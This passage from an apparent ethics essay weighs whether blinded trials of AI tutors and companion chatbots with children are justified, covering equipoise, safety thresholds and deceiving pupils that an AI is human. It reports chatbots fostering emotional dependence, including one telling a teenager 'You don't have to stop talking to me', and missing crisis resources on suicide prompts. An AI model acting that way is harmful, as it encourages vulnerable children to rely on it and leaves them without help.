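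| With which tutor do pupils score higher on a later test without AI? | An open trial with blinded marking, or step 1 if the names may affect effort | Yes |
| Which tutor do pupils prefer when they don't know its name? | A blinded trial at step 1 | Yes |

### When one arm may be worse

Random assignment is fair to children only if the existing evidence leaves real uncertainty about which arm is better for them. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise. In Mock and colleagues' tests, all 18 chatbots failed less often when they had instructions for protecting teenagers. Given that result, researchers could not justify giving half of a group of troubled teenagers a chatbot without such instructions just to find out whether the difference also appears in real life.

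If a company knows that one version of its product is less safe, it owes children the safer version rather than a place in a trial, because it can usually move every child to that version at once. The company might reply that its users already have the less safe version, so those who keep it lose nothing. This reasoning has some force when there isn't enough of a vaccine for everyone and a lottery is a fair way to share it, but software usually has no such shortage.

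Uncertainty about which version of a product is safer doesn't justify a trial unless both versions meet a minimum standard of safety. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, replies about substance use named a hotline far more often (58%, up from 4%), while replies about depression almost never did. Reasonable people could disagree about which version was safer overall. But both versions offered a resource on only 88% of the suicide and self-harm prompts that called for one, below Common Sense Media's threshold of 95%, so that uncertainty wouldn't justify testing either on children in crisis.

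Differences in teaching leave more room for uncertainty. One tutor may give away more answers but explain mistakes better, and nobody may know which matters more. Researchers can fairly test which matters more if they tell families about the known weakness, but they can't accept a higher risk of serious harm in return for better marks. If one tutor turns out to teach worse, the pupils who had it should get access to the better one afterwards, with extra lessons if they have fallen behind.

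### Two disclosed AI tutors for maths

Suppose a school wants to know which of two AI maths tutors helps its twelve-year-olds more. Families would know the names of both tutors but not which one their child is using. Adults and experts have already checked both tutors for errors and harmful replies, and simulated pupils have tried to get around their safeguards.

This trial needs children, because adults revising for an admissions test learn differently and simulated pupils are far too good at answering questions. The case for hiding the tutors' names depends on what the school measures. If it only wants scores on a test taken without AI, and neither name means much to the pupils, an open trial with outside markers would probably be enough. If it also wants to know which tutor pupils find clearer or use more, their beliefs about the two companies could distort the results.

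The blinded trial is justified in the second situation. It is also defensible in the first if pupils have strong opinions about the companies, because those opinions could affect how much they practise. The burden on families is small, as it usually is at step 1, but none of this justifies hiding the fact that a comparison is taking place.

### An AI tutor presented as human

A company might want to know whether pupils work harder for an AI if they believe it is a human teacher called Claire. If they do, part of the benefit of human tutoring may come from knowing that a person is there, and schools should hesitate before replacing tutors with software.

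The company can answer much of its question without deception. It can start with adults, as Vu and colleagues did. It can ask children to read the same feedback and imagine that it came from a teacher or from a program. Where the law allows, it can tell families that either a teacher or an AI will reply, and later compare pupils' effort with their guesses about who replied. This last comparison is weaker than an experiment with false labels because pupils who work harder may differ in other ways from those who don't.

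Younger adolescents may well react more strongly than adults. Kim and colleagues cite recent work in which some adolescents, particularly those under 15, described chatbots as "friends" similar to their human ones. This is a reason to doubt that results from adults apply to them, but it also makes the deception more serious, because a child who becomes attached to Claire could be hurt more by learning the truth.

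The trial isn't justified. Its commercial value is also doubtful, because California and the EU already restrict presenting some AI systems to children as human. A company that found Claire worked better might not be able to use Claire legally.

### Two companion chatbots for lonely 13-year-olds

A harder case is a trial of two companion chatbots for 13-year-olds who say they are lonely. Both tell the children they are AI. One is warm and promises to always be there, while the other is friendly but often reminds the child that it has no feelings. Families know that there are two versions but not which one their child has. Researchers measure loneliness after three months.

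One argument for a blinded trial is that if one chatbot style helps and the other harms, we should find out before millions more children use them. Lonely teenagers already use chatbots for company, and Kim and colleagues cite studies in which adults reported that relational chatbots made them less lonely because they felt heard.

But the children in this trial are the ones who call for the most caution. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other style or liked both. This suggests that the warm version would appeal most to those who might come to rely on it, though it doesn't show that chatbots caused their problems. Radesky and colleagues cite a study of 6- to 10-year-olds in which 65% believed an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% believed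 it could be trusted with a secret. Those children were younger than 13, but the misunderstanding may persist past that age.

Current products also handle attachment unevenly. When a tester told ChatGPT for Teens that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, in part, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In Mock and colleagues' simulations, instructions for protecting teenagers cut the failure rate on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, which is still high for a product that a lonely child would use every day.

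Blinding also makes it harder to recognise when the product is harming a child. A parent who notices her son withdrawing from his friends can't tell whether he has the version that tells him it will always be there. The researchers could tell her which version he has, but only once someone has recognised a problem, and a child who is slowly becoming dependent may not seem to need urgent help. When the trial ends, the researchers must either take away something he confides in or leave him with a product they introduced him to.

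The comparison also can't show whether a companion is better than none, which is the most important question. If loneliness falls in both groups, the companions may have helped, or the children may have made friends on their own. If it rises in both, researchers could still conclude that one companion is better than the other. To answer the question, they need a group without a companion, and they can't blind that comparison.

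This trial isn't justified at present. Researchers could begin by having experts rate the two companions blind, running a trial in lonely adults, and openly following teenagers who already use such products. If those studies were reassuring, the first trial with teenagers should probably enrol existing users and test whether a less relational style helps them, with their parents knowing which version they have and a clinician available. Its results would be harder to interpret than those of a blinded trial, but parents would know what to watch for.
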